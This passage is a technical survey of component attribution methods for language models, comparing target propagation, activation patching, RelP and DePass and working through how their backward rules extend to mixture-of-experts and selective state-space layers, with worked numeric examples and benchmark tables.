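# Component attribution in mixture-of-experts and state-space language models

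## What component attribution measures, and how the two architectures differ from a dense Transformer

Component attribution methods divide a language model's output score among the model's internal parts. For example, when a model predicts "Paris" after the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a component attribution method gives each attention head and neuron a number for how much it raised or lowered the score of "Paris". Researchers use these numbers to find the few parts worth studying by hand. The same methods can also score the tokens of the prompt.

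Most component attribution methods come from work on dense Transformers, in which every token passes through the same attention and feed-forward weights. Many open models now replace some of those layers with mixture-of-experts or selective state-space layers. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small feed-forward networks and sends each token through only a few of them. A selective state-space layer uses a running memory, updated at each token, instead of attention. Both kinds of layer still add their output to the residual stream, so the stream can still be broken down into a sum of layer outputs. Methods that propagate scores backward through a layer's internal operations are harder to apply to these layers.

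### The output score as a sum

At each token position a Transformer keeps one long vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out, the stream at any depth is therefore just the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. For a model with $L$ layers, with $a^{(l)}$ the output of the attention block and $f^{(l)}$ the output of the feed-forward block in layer $l$:

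$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}\right)$$

An attention block's output is itself the sum of its heads' outputs, and a feed-forward block's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs. A *component* is any part that adds a vector to the stream: a head, a neuron, an expert or a recurrent channel.

The model turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, the logit, and a softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The logit of a token is the dot product of the final vector with a vector $u$ that belongs to that token, its unembedding vector. A dot product distributes over a sum, so every component $c$ gets its own additive share:

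$$\text{logit} = u\cdot x^{(L)} = u\cdot x^{(0)} + \sum_{c} u\cdot c$$

Before the unembedding, the model normalizes the final vector by dividing it by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so this step is not linear. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution, which is to treat that factor as a constant. Normalization then becomes a linear map that folds into the neighbouring weights. A quantity is *frozen* when a method holds it at its value from the original forward pass. Nearly every attribution method freezes something, and much of the disagreement between methods is about which quantities to freeze.

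Many experiments use the difference between two logits as the target, say "Paris" minus "Rome", instead of a single logit. In that case, $u$ is the difference of the two unembedding vectors, and the rest of the algebra stays the same. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because an experiment that measures probability can miss components that suppress that answer.

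### Direct logit attribution and activation patching

Direct logit attribution uses the sum above directly and scores each component as $u\cdot c$. It requires one forward pass plus a dot product per component. Because a head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, its score can also be split by source token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up these token scores to get totals for whole spans of a prompt.

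The method measures only a component's direct effect on the output. Suppose an early head copies a name to the last position, and a later head reads the copy and boosts the matching token. The method attributes the boost to the later head, and attributes to the early head only the part of its own output that lies in the direction of $u$, which may be zero. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) note in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* that the embedding of an earlier token makes no direct contribution to the logits at a later position, because it affects them only through the layers in between.

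Direct logit attribution can also credit a component for output that later layers mostly remove. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a case in the 4-layer model GELU-4L. A head in the first layer writes a vector to the residual stream, and six of the eight heads in the third layer write roughly its negative, which removes about 90% of it. The later heads do this in response to the first-layer head's output. When the researchers blocked the path by which the six heads read that output, 91% of the vector remained after the third layer, compared with 12% normally.

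Janiak and colleagues then built four prompts on which the first head scores well. One ends "either on the top or on the", and the model predicts "bottom". Feeding the head unrelated text instead of the prompt did not change its score for "bottom", so the score did not depend on what the prompt said. They limit their claim to this one head in one small model, but direct logit attribution alone would not reveal the problem.

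Activation patching changes a component's output and measures the effect on the model's output, including indirect effects through later layers. In the version Zhang and Nanda describe, the experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and saves the activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt ("The Colosseum is in"). A third run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's output with its saved clean value. If the model answers "Paris" again, the component matters for that answer.

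*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the meaning of a patching result depends on the direction of the patch. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising puts corrupted values into a clean run to test whether it is necessary. The two tests can easily give different results. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, noising one of them changes nothing, so both look unimportant. If the behaviour requires both, denoising only one changes nothing.

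The first pattern occurs in real models as backup heads, which take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backup makes up about 70% of the lost effect, so patching measures around a third of the original head's normal contribution.

The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. In a factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda got peak effects two to five times higher when they corrupted the prompt with random noise than when they swapped in a similar name. They suspect that the noise pushes the model into states that never occur in ordinary use.

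Patching is slow because it needs a separate forward pass for each component, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and about 14,000 neurons in every feed-forward layer. On a reading-comprehension dataset with long prompts, Jantsch and colleagues measured about an hour and a half for activation patching on this model, and 129 seconds for their own method, target propagation, which carries $u$ backward through a partly frozen model in a single pass. Attribution patching is a faster but less precise alternative that estimates all the patching effects at once from a first-order Taylor expansion. *For What Reason?* (2026) applies it to the links between components.

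### Conservation, completeness and faithfulness

Three properties come up whenever people compare these methods, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

*Conservation* requires the scores entering a single operation to sum to the score leaving it. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) shows how a standard method, which scores an input as its value times the gradient, breaks this rule. Most current models use the SiLU function, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$ with $\sigma$ the logistic sigmoid, in their gates. At $x = 2$ its output is 1.76, but value times gradient gives 2.18 because the gradient has an extra term from the slope of $\sigma$. The operation therefore adds 24% to the total score. When this happens at every layer of a deep model, the totals end up far from the logit.

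*Completeness* means that all the scores sum to the change in output being explained. Direct logit attribution is complete when the normalization is frozen, because its scores for the embedding and all components then add up to the logit. Activation patching is not complete. If a behaviour depends on two components jointly, corrupting either one destroys it, so each gets the full effect and their scores sum to twice that effect.

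For methods that trace indirect effects, completeness has to be defined over one cross-section of the model, such as all the input tokens. When a late head uses an early head's output, both heads' scores include the same contribution to the logit, so adding the scores counts that contribution twice.

*Faithfulness* is agreement between the scores and how the output changes when someone alters the scored parts. It is the only one of the three that requires an experiment. Completeness does not imply faithfulness. In GELU-4L, the later heads' negative scores offset the first head's spurious credit, so the total is correct but the individual scores are misleading.

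The usual experiment ranks the parts by score and ablates them in order. Jantsch and colleagues use two measures, both based on the probability of the correct next token:

- *Disruption*: remove the $K$ top-ranked parts and keep the rest. If the ranking is good, the probability collapses early, so lower is better.
- *Recovery*: remove everything except the $K$ top-ranked parts. If the ranking is good, a few parts suffice to bring the probability back, so higher is better.

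They sweep $K$, take the area under each curve and report recovery minus disruption as a total.

These scores mean little without a random ranking for comparison. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a random ranking of input tokens scored 14 on disruption and 23 on recovery in a factual completion task, but 84 and 86 on movie reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words. Recovery can also exceed 100%, because keeping only the top-ranked components removes the ones that opposed the answer. In one experiment, the target's probability rose above 140% of its normal value.

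"Remove" here means setting a vector to zero, which is convenient but a bit crude because zero has no special meaning inside a trained network. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, warns that zero ablation is out of distribution by construction, and Heimersheim and Nanda regard replacement by the dataset mean as slightly more principled. A poor disruption or recovery score can therefore come from the ablation as well as the attribution.

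### The three layers

In what follows, $x$ is the normalized residual-stream vector that a layer receives at one position. Current dense models mostly use a SwiGLU feed-forward layer. Each neuron $n$ has three weight vectors, for the gate, up and down projections:

$$f(x) = \sum_{n} \mathrm{SiLU}\!\left(w_G^{(n)}\cdot x\right)\left(w_U^{(n)}\cdot x\right) w_D^{(n)}$$

The up projection $w_U^{(n)}\cdot x$ is the *content path*, which carries information. The gate is the *control path*, through which the input sets how much of that information moves. Attention has the same division, with value vectors carrying the content and the attention weights, a softmax over query-key scores, controlling it. Both blocks are linear when the control path is frozen. Otherwise, a neuron is a product of two factors that each depend on the input, and a method needs a rule for splitting the score between them.

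A mixture-of-experts layer has $N$ networks $E_1,\dots,E_N$, the experts, each typically a SwiGLU layer of its own. A small router network computes a score per expert, and the layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores:

$$r = R(x), \qquad \mathcal{K} = \text{top-}k(r), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{K}} e^{r_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}} g_i\,E_i(x) \;\left[+\,E_{\text{shared}}(x)\right]$$

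*Expert selection* is the discrete choice of the set $\mathcal{K}$, and the *gate weight* $g_i$ is the continuous number that multiplies a selected expert's output. The bracketed term represents a shared expert, which some models run on every token regardless of the router. Some models apply the softmax only to the selected experts, as written here, while others apply it to all of them.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call mixture-of-experts the dominant choice for scaling language models. Open examples include Mixtral-8x7B (December 2023), OLMoE-1B-7B (September 2024), DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), Qwen3-30B-A3B (April 2025) and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B (June 2025). Mixtral runs 25% of its experts on each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs about 6%.

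A selective state-space layer reads the sequence in order and keeps a hidden state $h_t$, which starts at zero:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

$A_t$ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, $B_t$ controls how the current token enters the state, and $C_t$ controls how the layer reads the state out. "Selective" means that all three depend on the input at position $t$, whereas $D$ is a fixed weight. The layer then multiplies $y_t$ by a SiLU gate and projects the result, channel by channel, back into the residual stream.

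The best-known state-space design is Mamba (December 2023). Its open language models range from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Newer open models, such as IBM's Granite 4.0 (October 2025) and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025), mix Mamba-type layers with attention.

Much of this is familiar to a method built for dense Transformers. The table sets each operation beside its nearest dense relative.

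| Layer | Operation | Nearest dense relative | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | gate times up projection | itself | none |
| Mixture of experts | sum over selected experts | sum over heads or neurons | none, with gate weights frozen |
| Mixture of experts | gate weights $g_i$ | attention softmax | a third input-dependent factor on every neuron |
| Mixture of experts | expert selection | none | a discrete choice, with no useful gradient |
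| State space | skip term $D x_t$ | any linear map | none |
| State space | recurrence through $h_t$ | attention over earlier positions | a path through every position in between |
| State space | input-dependent $A_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$ | attention scores | a chain of control factors that grows with distance |
| State space | SiLU gate on the output | SwiGLU gate | none |

Unlike the other operations, expert selection is discrete. A small change in $x$ either leaves the selected set unchanged or swaps one expert for another, so the derivative of the selection is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. The layer also runs only the selected experts. If it selects eight, the ninth-ranked expert has no output vector to score, even if it narrowly missed selection.

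Gate weights also complicate attribution, even though dense methods already handle the softmax in attention. The router's softmax distributes weight over whole expert networks rather than positions. If experts 3 and 5 are both selected, raising the score of expert 3 lowers the weight of expert 5 and of every other selected expert.

For the state-space layer, it helps to write the recurrence out in full:

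$$y_t = \sum_{s\le t} C_t\,A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1}\,B_s\,x_s \;+\; D x_t$$

Like attention, this is a weighted sum over the current and earlier positions, and it is linear in the content $x_s$ once the weights are frozen. In attention, the weight on an earlier token comes from one softmax. Here, the weight on a token 1,000 positions back is a product of 1,002 matrices, each of which depends on the input at its own position, so a small $A$ at any token in between can shrink the contribution to almost nothing. A method that freezes all of these matrices gives that intermediate token no credit for the reduction, and one that leaves them unfrozen has to divide a single score among all the tokens that shaped the product.

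## How target propagation works in a dense gated Transformer

Target propagation scores every head, neuron and prompt token using one forward and one backward pass. Jantsch and colleagues introduced it in March 2026 as Dual Path Attribution, and a later version of the paper calls it Layer-wise Target Propagation. They designed it for dense Transformers with SwiGLU feed-forward layers, and it has a separate backward rule for each operation in these models. Most of these operations also appear in experts and state-space layers, so any weakness in a rule carries over to them.

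### Carrying the target backward

The obvious way to measure an early component's indirect effect is to push its output forward through the rest of the model. Suppose that everything after the component has been frozen into one linear map $M$. The component's output $c$ then reaches the end of the model as $Mc$, and its score is $u\cdot Mc$, with $u$ the unembedding vector. This takes a separate pass for every component, but the same number comes from moving the map to the other side of the dot product:

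$$u\cdot(Mc) = (M^{\top}u)\cdot c$$

The vector $M^{\top}u$ does not depend on $c$, so a method can compute it once and reuse it for every component that writes to the same place in the stream. This vector is the *effective target*, written $t$ below. Jantsch and colleagues call their backward maps "inverse functions", but the method applies the transpose of a frozen map, not its inverse, much as ordinary backpropagation does.

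The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model once on the prompt and store the attention weights, gate values, normalization factors and component outputs.
2. Set the effective target to $u$ at the position that makes the prediction, and to zero at every other position.
3. Carry the target down through each layer, first through the feed-forward block and then through attention.
4. Take the dot product of each component's stored output with the effective target at the point where the component writes to the stream.

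With $g_n$ the backward rule for neuron $n$ and $g_h$ the one for head $h$, step 3 is

$$t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = t^{(l)} + \sum_n g_n\!\left(t^{(l)}\right), \qquad t^{(l-1)} = t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \sum_h g_h\!\left(t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\right)$$

The first term on each right-hand side comes from the residual connection, which carries a vector in the stream past a layer unchanged. It carries the target back unchanged too, and each block then adds the directions it reads to the target. A neuron in layer $l$ gets the score of its output against $t^{(l)}$, and a head gets the score of its output against $t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}$. A prompt token gets the score of its embedding against $t^{(0)}$ at its own position.

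Direct logit attribution can miss an early head that copies a name for a later head to read. When the effective target reaches the early head's layer, it includes the direction that the later head reads through its value weights, so the early head gets credit for writing along that direction.

If a method freezes all gates and attention weights, $M$ is linear and the procedure is exact for that frozen model. However, a component then gets no credit for changing a gate or where a later head attends. Target propagation also sends part of the target along these control paths, which requires a linear substitute for each nonlinearity and a way to divide each product between its factors.

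### The rule for a gated neuron

For one SwiGLU neuron, write $s = w_G\cdot x$ for the gate pre-activation, $v = w_U\cdot x$ for the content, and $\lambda = w_D\cdot t$ for the amount by which the neuron's output direction counts toward the target. The neuron's score is

$$S = \mathrm{SiLU}(s)\; v\; \lambda$$

The *up path* freezes the gate. What remains is linear in $x$, and its backward rule is

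$$g_{\text{up}}(t) = \mathrm{SiLU}(s)\,\lambda\, w_U$$

The *gate path* freezes the content instead, which leaves the nonlinear function $\mathrm{SiLU}(s)$. Jantsch and colleagues replace it by $s$ times the constant $\mathrm{SiLU}(s)/s$. This is the *ratio rule*, and it gives

$$g_{\text{gate}}(t) = \frac{\mathrm{SiLU}(s)}{s}\, v\,\lambda\, w_G$$

The formula in the paper's main text omits the factor $v$, but the derivation in the appendix includes it. The appendix is correct, because without $v$ the path does not return the neuron's score.

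Both rules apply to the normalized vector $x$. To get a target for the stream itself, the method multiplies the result by the layer's learned normalization weights and divides by the stored normalization factor.

Each path alone returns the whole score, since $x\cdot g_{\text{up}} = x\cdot g_{\text{gate}} = S$. Adding the two would count everything twice. The *product split* therefore weights them:

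$$g_n(t) = \mu_{\text{up}}\,g_{\text{up}}(t) + \mu_{\text{gate}}\,g_{\text{gate}}(t), \qquad \mu_{\text{up}} + \mu_{\text{gate}} = 1$$

Jantsch and colleagues assign one half to each path. For a neuron with $s = 2$, $v = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, $\mathrm{SiLU}(2)$ is about 1.76, so the neuron's score is $1.76 \times 3 \times 0.5 \approx 2.64$. Each path contributes about 1.32, and the two add up to the full score. With the main-text version of the gate rule, the gate path would contribute only 0.44 and the total would be 1.76, a third too low.

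Gradient times input gives 5.91 for the same neuron. The up path contributes its full 2.64. The gate path contributes 3.27 rather than 2.64 because the slope of SiLU at 2 is 1.09, while the ratio is 0.88. Most of the excess in the total comes from counting the product twice, and the steeper slope adds the rest. If the layer below has neurons in the same state, it inflates the score again by the same factor, so two such layers multiply the total by five. Jantsch and colleagues say one reason for the weights is to keep the effective target from growing out of control in this way.

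Any pair of weights that sums to one gives the same total, 2.64, so conservation does not determine the weights. They only affect how the score divides among earlier components. Suppose one earlier component supplies the entire gate input of 2 and another supplies the entire content of 3. The table compares each component's score with the drop in the neuron's score when that component is set to zero and the normalization is held fixed.

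| Rule | Gate supplier | Content supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate frozen, all weight on content | 0 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Even split | 1.32 | 1.32 | 2.64 |
| 80% on the gate path | 2.11 | 0.53 | 2.64 |
| Gradient times input | 3.27 | 2.64 | 5.91 |
| Drop when the supplier goes to zero | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |

Removing either supplier reduces the product to zero, so no conservative split can match both drops. In this example, gradient times input comes closer to the two drops, even though its attributions sum to more than the product. Conservation alone is therefore a poor test of an attribution rule for products.

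### Why the ratio rule suits SiLU and fails for softmax

The ratio rule requires a function that is zero when its input is zero. For SiLU, the ratio $\mathrm{SiLU}(s)/s$ is the logistic sigmoid of $s$, which lies between 0 and 1 and equals one half at $s = 0$. Freezing the ratio therefore means freezing the sigmoid, and multiplying the frozen value by $s$ gives the exact output. The rule also works for GPT-2's activation function, GELU, which is $s$ times a different bounded function.

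Softmax gives nonzero outputs even when all its inputs are zero. If a head gives four positions a score of zero each, every position gets an attention weight of 0.25. No multiple of zero equals 0.25, so conservation fails. When scores are close to zero, the ratio of weight to score becomes very large. With two positions and scores of 0.01 and −0.01, the weights are about 0.505 and 0.495, so the ratios are about 50 and −50. The rule would therefore send very large targets of opposite sign through two positions that have almost the same weight.

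A second problem is that the attribution would depend on an offset that has no effect on the model, because adding 10 to every score in a softmax changes all the ratios but none of the weights.

### The rules for an attention head

For an attention head, let $a_{ij}$ be the weight with which position $i$ attends to position $j$, and let $c_{ij}$ be the dot product of the target at position $i$ with what the head would write there if it attended only to $j$. The head's score at position $i$ is the weighted average

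$$S_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

The *value path* freezes the attention weights. Position $j$ then receives a target from every position that attended to it:

$$g_{V,j}(t) = W_V^{\top} W_O^{\top} \sum_{i\ge j} a_{ij}\, t_i$$

Here $W_V$ is the head's value projection and $W_O$ its output projection. The value path moves the target directly to other positions. In the frozen model, only this path can give an earlier token credit for a later prediction.

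For the query and key paths, Jantsch and colleagues differentiate the softmax instead of using a ratio. They take this step from Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, a method from the layer-wise relevance propagation family, whose members pass the output score down through a network under conservation rules. Let $s_{ij}$ be the attention score before the softmax. The derivative of the head's score is

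$$\delta_{ij} = \frac{\partial S_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\left(c_{ij} - S_i\right)$$

If position $j$ contributes more than the head's current average, attending to it more strongly raises the output score. If it contributes less, the extra attention lowers the output score. The attention score is itself a product of a query $q_i$ and a key $k_j$, divided by the square root of the head dimension $d_h$, so each path freezes the other factor:

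$$g_{Q,i}(t) = W_Q^{\top}R_i^{\top}\sum_{j\le i}\delta_{ij}\frac{k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad g_{K,j}(t) = W_K^{\top}R_j^{\top}\sum_{i\ge j}\delta_{ij}\frac{q_i}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The rotation $R_i$ encodes a token's position in these models, and its transpose undoes the rotation. The head's backward rule combines the paths, weighting the value path by one half and the query and key paths by one quarter each.

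Unlike the ratio rule, this rule is unaffected by a constant added to all the scores, because the $\delta_{ij}$ for one query position sum to zero. But it does not conserve $S_i$. The query path returns $\sum_j \delta_{ij}s_{ij}$, which is the covariance, under the attention weights, between the attention scores and the contributions $c_{ij}$, and this need not equal $S_i$.

For example, suppose a head attends to two positions with attention scores of 2 and 0 and contributions of 1 and 0. The attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the head's score is 0.88. The value path returns 0.88, but the query and key paths return only 0.21 each. Their weighted sum is 0.55, so 38% of the score is lost. If both positions made the same contribution, the query and key paths would return zero. This is reasonable, since it would not matter where the head attended, but the head would pass on only half of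 its score. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their softmax rule breaks completeness, and say they accept this in exchange for a more robust gradient.

### The same operations in AttnLRP, RelP and DePass

Relevance propagation and target propagation are close in practice, although the first carries scores downward and the second carries a vector. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies relevance propagation to forecasting models. It closely follows AttnLRP's efficient form, computing the scores as input times a modified gradient in a single backward pass, with altered rules at the nonlinearities, attention and normalization. The modified gradient plays the same role as the effective target.

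The ratio rule, which multiplies $s$ by the frozen ratio, has the same effect as the identity rule described in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). The identity rule gives the input of an element-wise activation function exactly the relevance of its output. According to that paper, early versions of relevance propagation for Transformers skipped the feed-forward blocks and used special rules only within attention.

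*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) puts such rules into attribution patching. Attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's activation between two prompts by a gradient, and RelP replaces that gradient with a relevance-propagation coefficient. For a product of a gate and its content, RelP uses the half-rule, which also appears in MambaLRP. In code, the half-rule keeps half of the product and treats the other half as a constant. This halves the gradient, so with the sigmoid frozen as well, the result for the example neuron is again 2.64. With the plain linear-layer rule, RelP and target propagation with even weights therefore treat a gated neuron identically. They differ in attention, where RelP freezes the attention weights and assigns no relevance to queries and keys.

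*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the hidden state at every position into a sum of parts, for instance one part per prompt token. It runs all the parts forward through the model together, with the attention weights and neuron activations frozen. Attention and normalization are then linear, so they need no further rule. For each neuron, DePass computes how much each part adds to the input and divides the whole output among the parts by a softmax over these amounts.

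| Operation | Target propagation | RelP | DePass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | factor frozen | factor frozen | factor frozen |
| SiLU or GELU | frozen ratio | frozen ratio | activation frozen, output shared by softmax |
| Gate times content | weighted paths, half each | half-rule, same result | no separate rule for the two factors |
| Attention weights | half the weight goes to queries and keys | frozen | frozen |
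| Needs a second prompt | no | yes | no |
| Cost | one backward pass | one backward pass | grows with the number of parts |

DePass is complete by construction, so its scores add up to the logit. Its softmax shares are harder to justify. They are always positive, so a part that pushes a neuron's input down still receives some of the neuron's output. They also depend on how many parts there are. If one token adds 3 to a neuron's input and 100 other tokens add nothing, the first token gets $e^3/(e^3 + 100)$, or about 17%, and the others share the remaining 83%. In an appendix, Hong and colleagues compare other ways of dividing the output.

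In the DePass paper's tests on Llama-2-13b-chat, removing the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the right answer substantially more than removing those chosen by gradient and attention baselines. In tests that kept only the top tokens, all the methods performed about equally well, with attention-based ones slightly ahead.

Hong and colleagues also used the scores to reduce the effect of misleading prompts. They gave Llama-2-7b-chat false information along with a factual question, which cut its accuracy from 58% to 10%. Then they masked the tokens that contributed most to an internal direction associated with untruthful text. Accuracy rose to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier method that checks whether each token's own hidden state aligns with that direction. The earlier method did better on multiple-choice questions with the two Qwen2 models.

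The evidence for RelP comes mostly from *indirect object identification*, a standard task in which the model must complete text such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built 100 prompt pairs that swap the two names and measured how well each fast method's results correlate with those of activation patching. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better across seven other models.

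RelP's gains were smaller on attention outputs. This may be partly because RelP freezes the attention weights, which means a head gets no credit if it affects the answer only by changing where a later head attends. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that better attention rules could help.

### Tests on heads and neurons

Jantsch and colleagues ranked all heads and neurons by score, then removed or restored them in order. The table gives recovery minus disruption for factual completion and indirect object identification (IOI). "Head size" is a baseline that ranks attention heads by the magnitude of their activations and does not use the target token.

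| Model | Task | Random | Head size | Attribution patching | Target propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | facts | 8 | 93 | 81 | **124** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI | 6 | **93** | 84 | 87 |
| Llama-2-7B | facts | 5 | 90 | 121 | **136** |
| Llama-2-7B | IOI | 4 | 91 | 76 | **127** |
| Qwen3-4B | facts | 9 | 72 | 42 | **104** |
| Qwen3-4B | IOI | 5 | **82** | 32 | 55 |
| Mistral-7B | facts | 4 | 91 | 108 | **144** |
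| Mistral-7B | IOI | 2 | 94 | 105 | **172** |
| Qwen2.5-32B | facts | 5 | 70 | 52 | **188** |
| GPT-2 Large | facts | 7 | 60 | **231** | 191 |
| GPT-2 Large | IOI | 6 | 75 | **142** | 112 |

Target propagation has the highest total in seven of the eleven rows. The other baselines do worse on Llama-3.1-8B. On facts, ranking components by output size scores 67, and the plain gradient scores 27. Nearly all of these differences come from recovery. Disruption does not distinguish target propagation from attribution patching, because it is 0.00 in every row for the first and at most 0.01 for the second.

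Somewhat surprisingly, target propagation can do worse than head size, which contains no information about the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, target propagation restores the right name with very few components. The name's probability then overshoots before dipping as the opposing components return, and this dip lowers the area under the curve.

Jantsch and colleagues offer two explanations for the dip. Their method traces the logit of the correct token, so it misses components that help by suppressing competing tokens. The linear approximation may also underestimate the importance of some parts of the IOI circuit.

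A total of 188 on Qwen2.5-32B means that, on average over the sweep, the partial models gave the right answer almost twice the probability that the full model gave it. Such high totals are good evidence that the scores separate helpful components from harmful ones, but weaker evidence that the scores reproduce what the full model does, because the full model includes the harmful components too.

GPT-2 Large is the only model in the table without gated feed-forward layers, and attribution patching performs best on both tasks there. In the RelP experiments, attribution patching was useless for the feed-forward outputs of the same model, but the two results come from quite different tests. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored whole layer outputs and compared the scores with the effects of swapping in another prompt's activations. Jantsch and colleagues ranked individual heads and neurons and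 set them to zero. A method can rank the most useful components well and still estimate the effects of whole layers badly, so neither test alone shows whether attribution patching is good or bad on GPT-2 Large.

### Tests on prompt tokens, and the cost

For prompt tokens, target propagation had the best total on all three tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 28 against the best baseline's 20 on factual completion, and 30 against 12 on movie reviews. On reading comprehension it led by only 75 to 72, and the best baseline was the average attention weight, which requires no extra computation. DePass scored well below target propagation on all three tasks. On movie reviews it scored −16, worse than a random ranking. The softmax shares may be part of the reason, since a review has many tokens that add little to any given neuron.

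Jantsch and colleagues' method, target propagation, does not achieve the highest faithfulness in all of their results, although they write in several table captions that it consistently does. DePass beats it 20.5 to 15.8 on factual completion with Qwen3-4B, and average attention beats it 32 to 26 on movie reviews with Llama-2-7B.

Target propagation has a clearer advantage in speed. On the long reading-comprehension prompts, it was about 40 times faster than both DePass and activation patching. DePass was as slow as activation patching because it has to carry a separate copy of the hidden state for every component and can fit only some of the copies in memory at once. On short factual prompts, the gap shrank to 5 seconds against 15. Memory use was similar for all three methods, at 16 to 18 GB on the long prompts, with target propagation using slightly more than the others.

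### How much weight the control paths should get

Conservation does not determine the weights, so Jantsch and colleagues varied them. In their main sweep, the content paths (value in attention blocks and up in MLP blocks) each get weight $p$. The control paths get the rest in each block, with $(1-p)/2$ each for queries and keys and $1-p$ for the gate.

Prompt-token scores were usually best with 50 to 70% of the weight on content. But component scores were best at around $p = 0.2$, with about 80% of the weight on the gates, queries and keys, and got much worse as the share on content rose above that. Jantsch and colleagues conclude that the role of an individual head or neuron depends heavily on how it steers later computation.

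They still use $p = 0.5$ in all their main experiments as a compromise, so the component results in the table above do not come from the best setting they found. The sweep is also a reason to be wary of ranking components with methods that freeze all the control paths. It does not show why 0.2 is better than 0.5, and no derivation predicts the best value for a new model or a new kind of gate.

### What the two versions say about other architectures

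In the first version of the paper, Jantsch and colleagues list architecture as a limitation. They say the method does not work without modification on mixture-of-experts models, because of their discrete routing, or on state-space models such as Mamba. Someone would first have to derive new inverse functions by hand for these models' nonlinear operations. According to Jantsch and colleagues, this work would only have to be done once, and the method would then be as fast as it is on dense models.

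Another limitation of that version applies to any such extension. The method drops the terms that describe how two inputs act together, so its scores can be wrong when a control path and a content path are strongly coupled. The example neuron, with two factors, is a mild case. The approximation is expected to hold best where small changes have nearly linear effects.

The later version no longer lists mixture-of-experts and Mamba models as a limitation. It adds the GPT-2 Large results, which extend the tests to a dense model with an ungated feed-forward layer, but it tests neither architecture. Among the dense-model methods compared here, only AttnLRP was tested on either one. Achtibat and colleagues evaluated it on Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model.

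## Attributing to experts when the routing is held fixed

The easiest way to extend target propagation to a mixture-of-experts layer is to freeze the routing (the expert selection and the gate weights). The layer then becomes a weighted sum of ordinary SwiGLU layers, and the dense rules apply to every neuron in it with one extra constant. However, this gives earlier components no credit for influencing the router, which needs its own rules.

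### The neuron rule with one more constant

At one token position, write $s_{i,n}$ for the gate pre-activation of neuron $n$ in expert $i$, and $v_{i,n}$ for its content. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}}\sum_n g_i\,\mathrm{SiLU}(s_{i,n})\,v_{i,n}\,w_D^{(i,n)} + E_{\text{shared}}(x)$$

A frozen $g_i$ is a constant, so it can be multiplied into the down-projection vector $w_D^{(i,n)}$. The result is a dense SwiGLU layer made up of the selected experts' neurons, which may be a different set for the next token.

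With the routing fixed, a mixture-of-experts layer has no more neurons to score than a dense layer of the usual size. According to *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), OLMoE runs 8 experts per token in each layer, with 1,024 neurons per expert, so 8,192 of the layer's 65,536 expert neurons need a score. Llama-7B, a dense model, has 11,008 neurons per layer.

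With $t$ the effective target and $\lambda_{i,n} = w_D^{(i,n)}\cdot t$, the score of a neuron inside an expert is

$$S_{i,n} = g_i\,\mathrm{SiLU}(s_{i,n})\,v_{i,n}\,\lambda_{i,n}$$

The two backward rules that Jantsch and colleagues derive for a dense neuron pick up the same factor:

$$g_{\text{up}}(t) = g_i\,\mathrm{SiLU}(s_{i,n})\,\lambda_{i,n}\,w_U^{(i,n)}, \qquad g_{\text{gate}}(t) = g_i\,\frac{\mathrm{SiLU}(s_{i,n})}{s_{i,n}}\,v_{i,n}\,\lambda_{i,n}\,w_G^{(i,n)}$$

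Each path still returns the neuron's whole score, so the product split works as before. The example neuron from the previous section had a score of 2.64. In an expert with a gate weight of 0.3, its score would be 0.79, and an even split would send about 0.40 down each path.

The scores of whole experts follow by addition:

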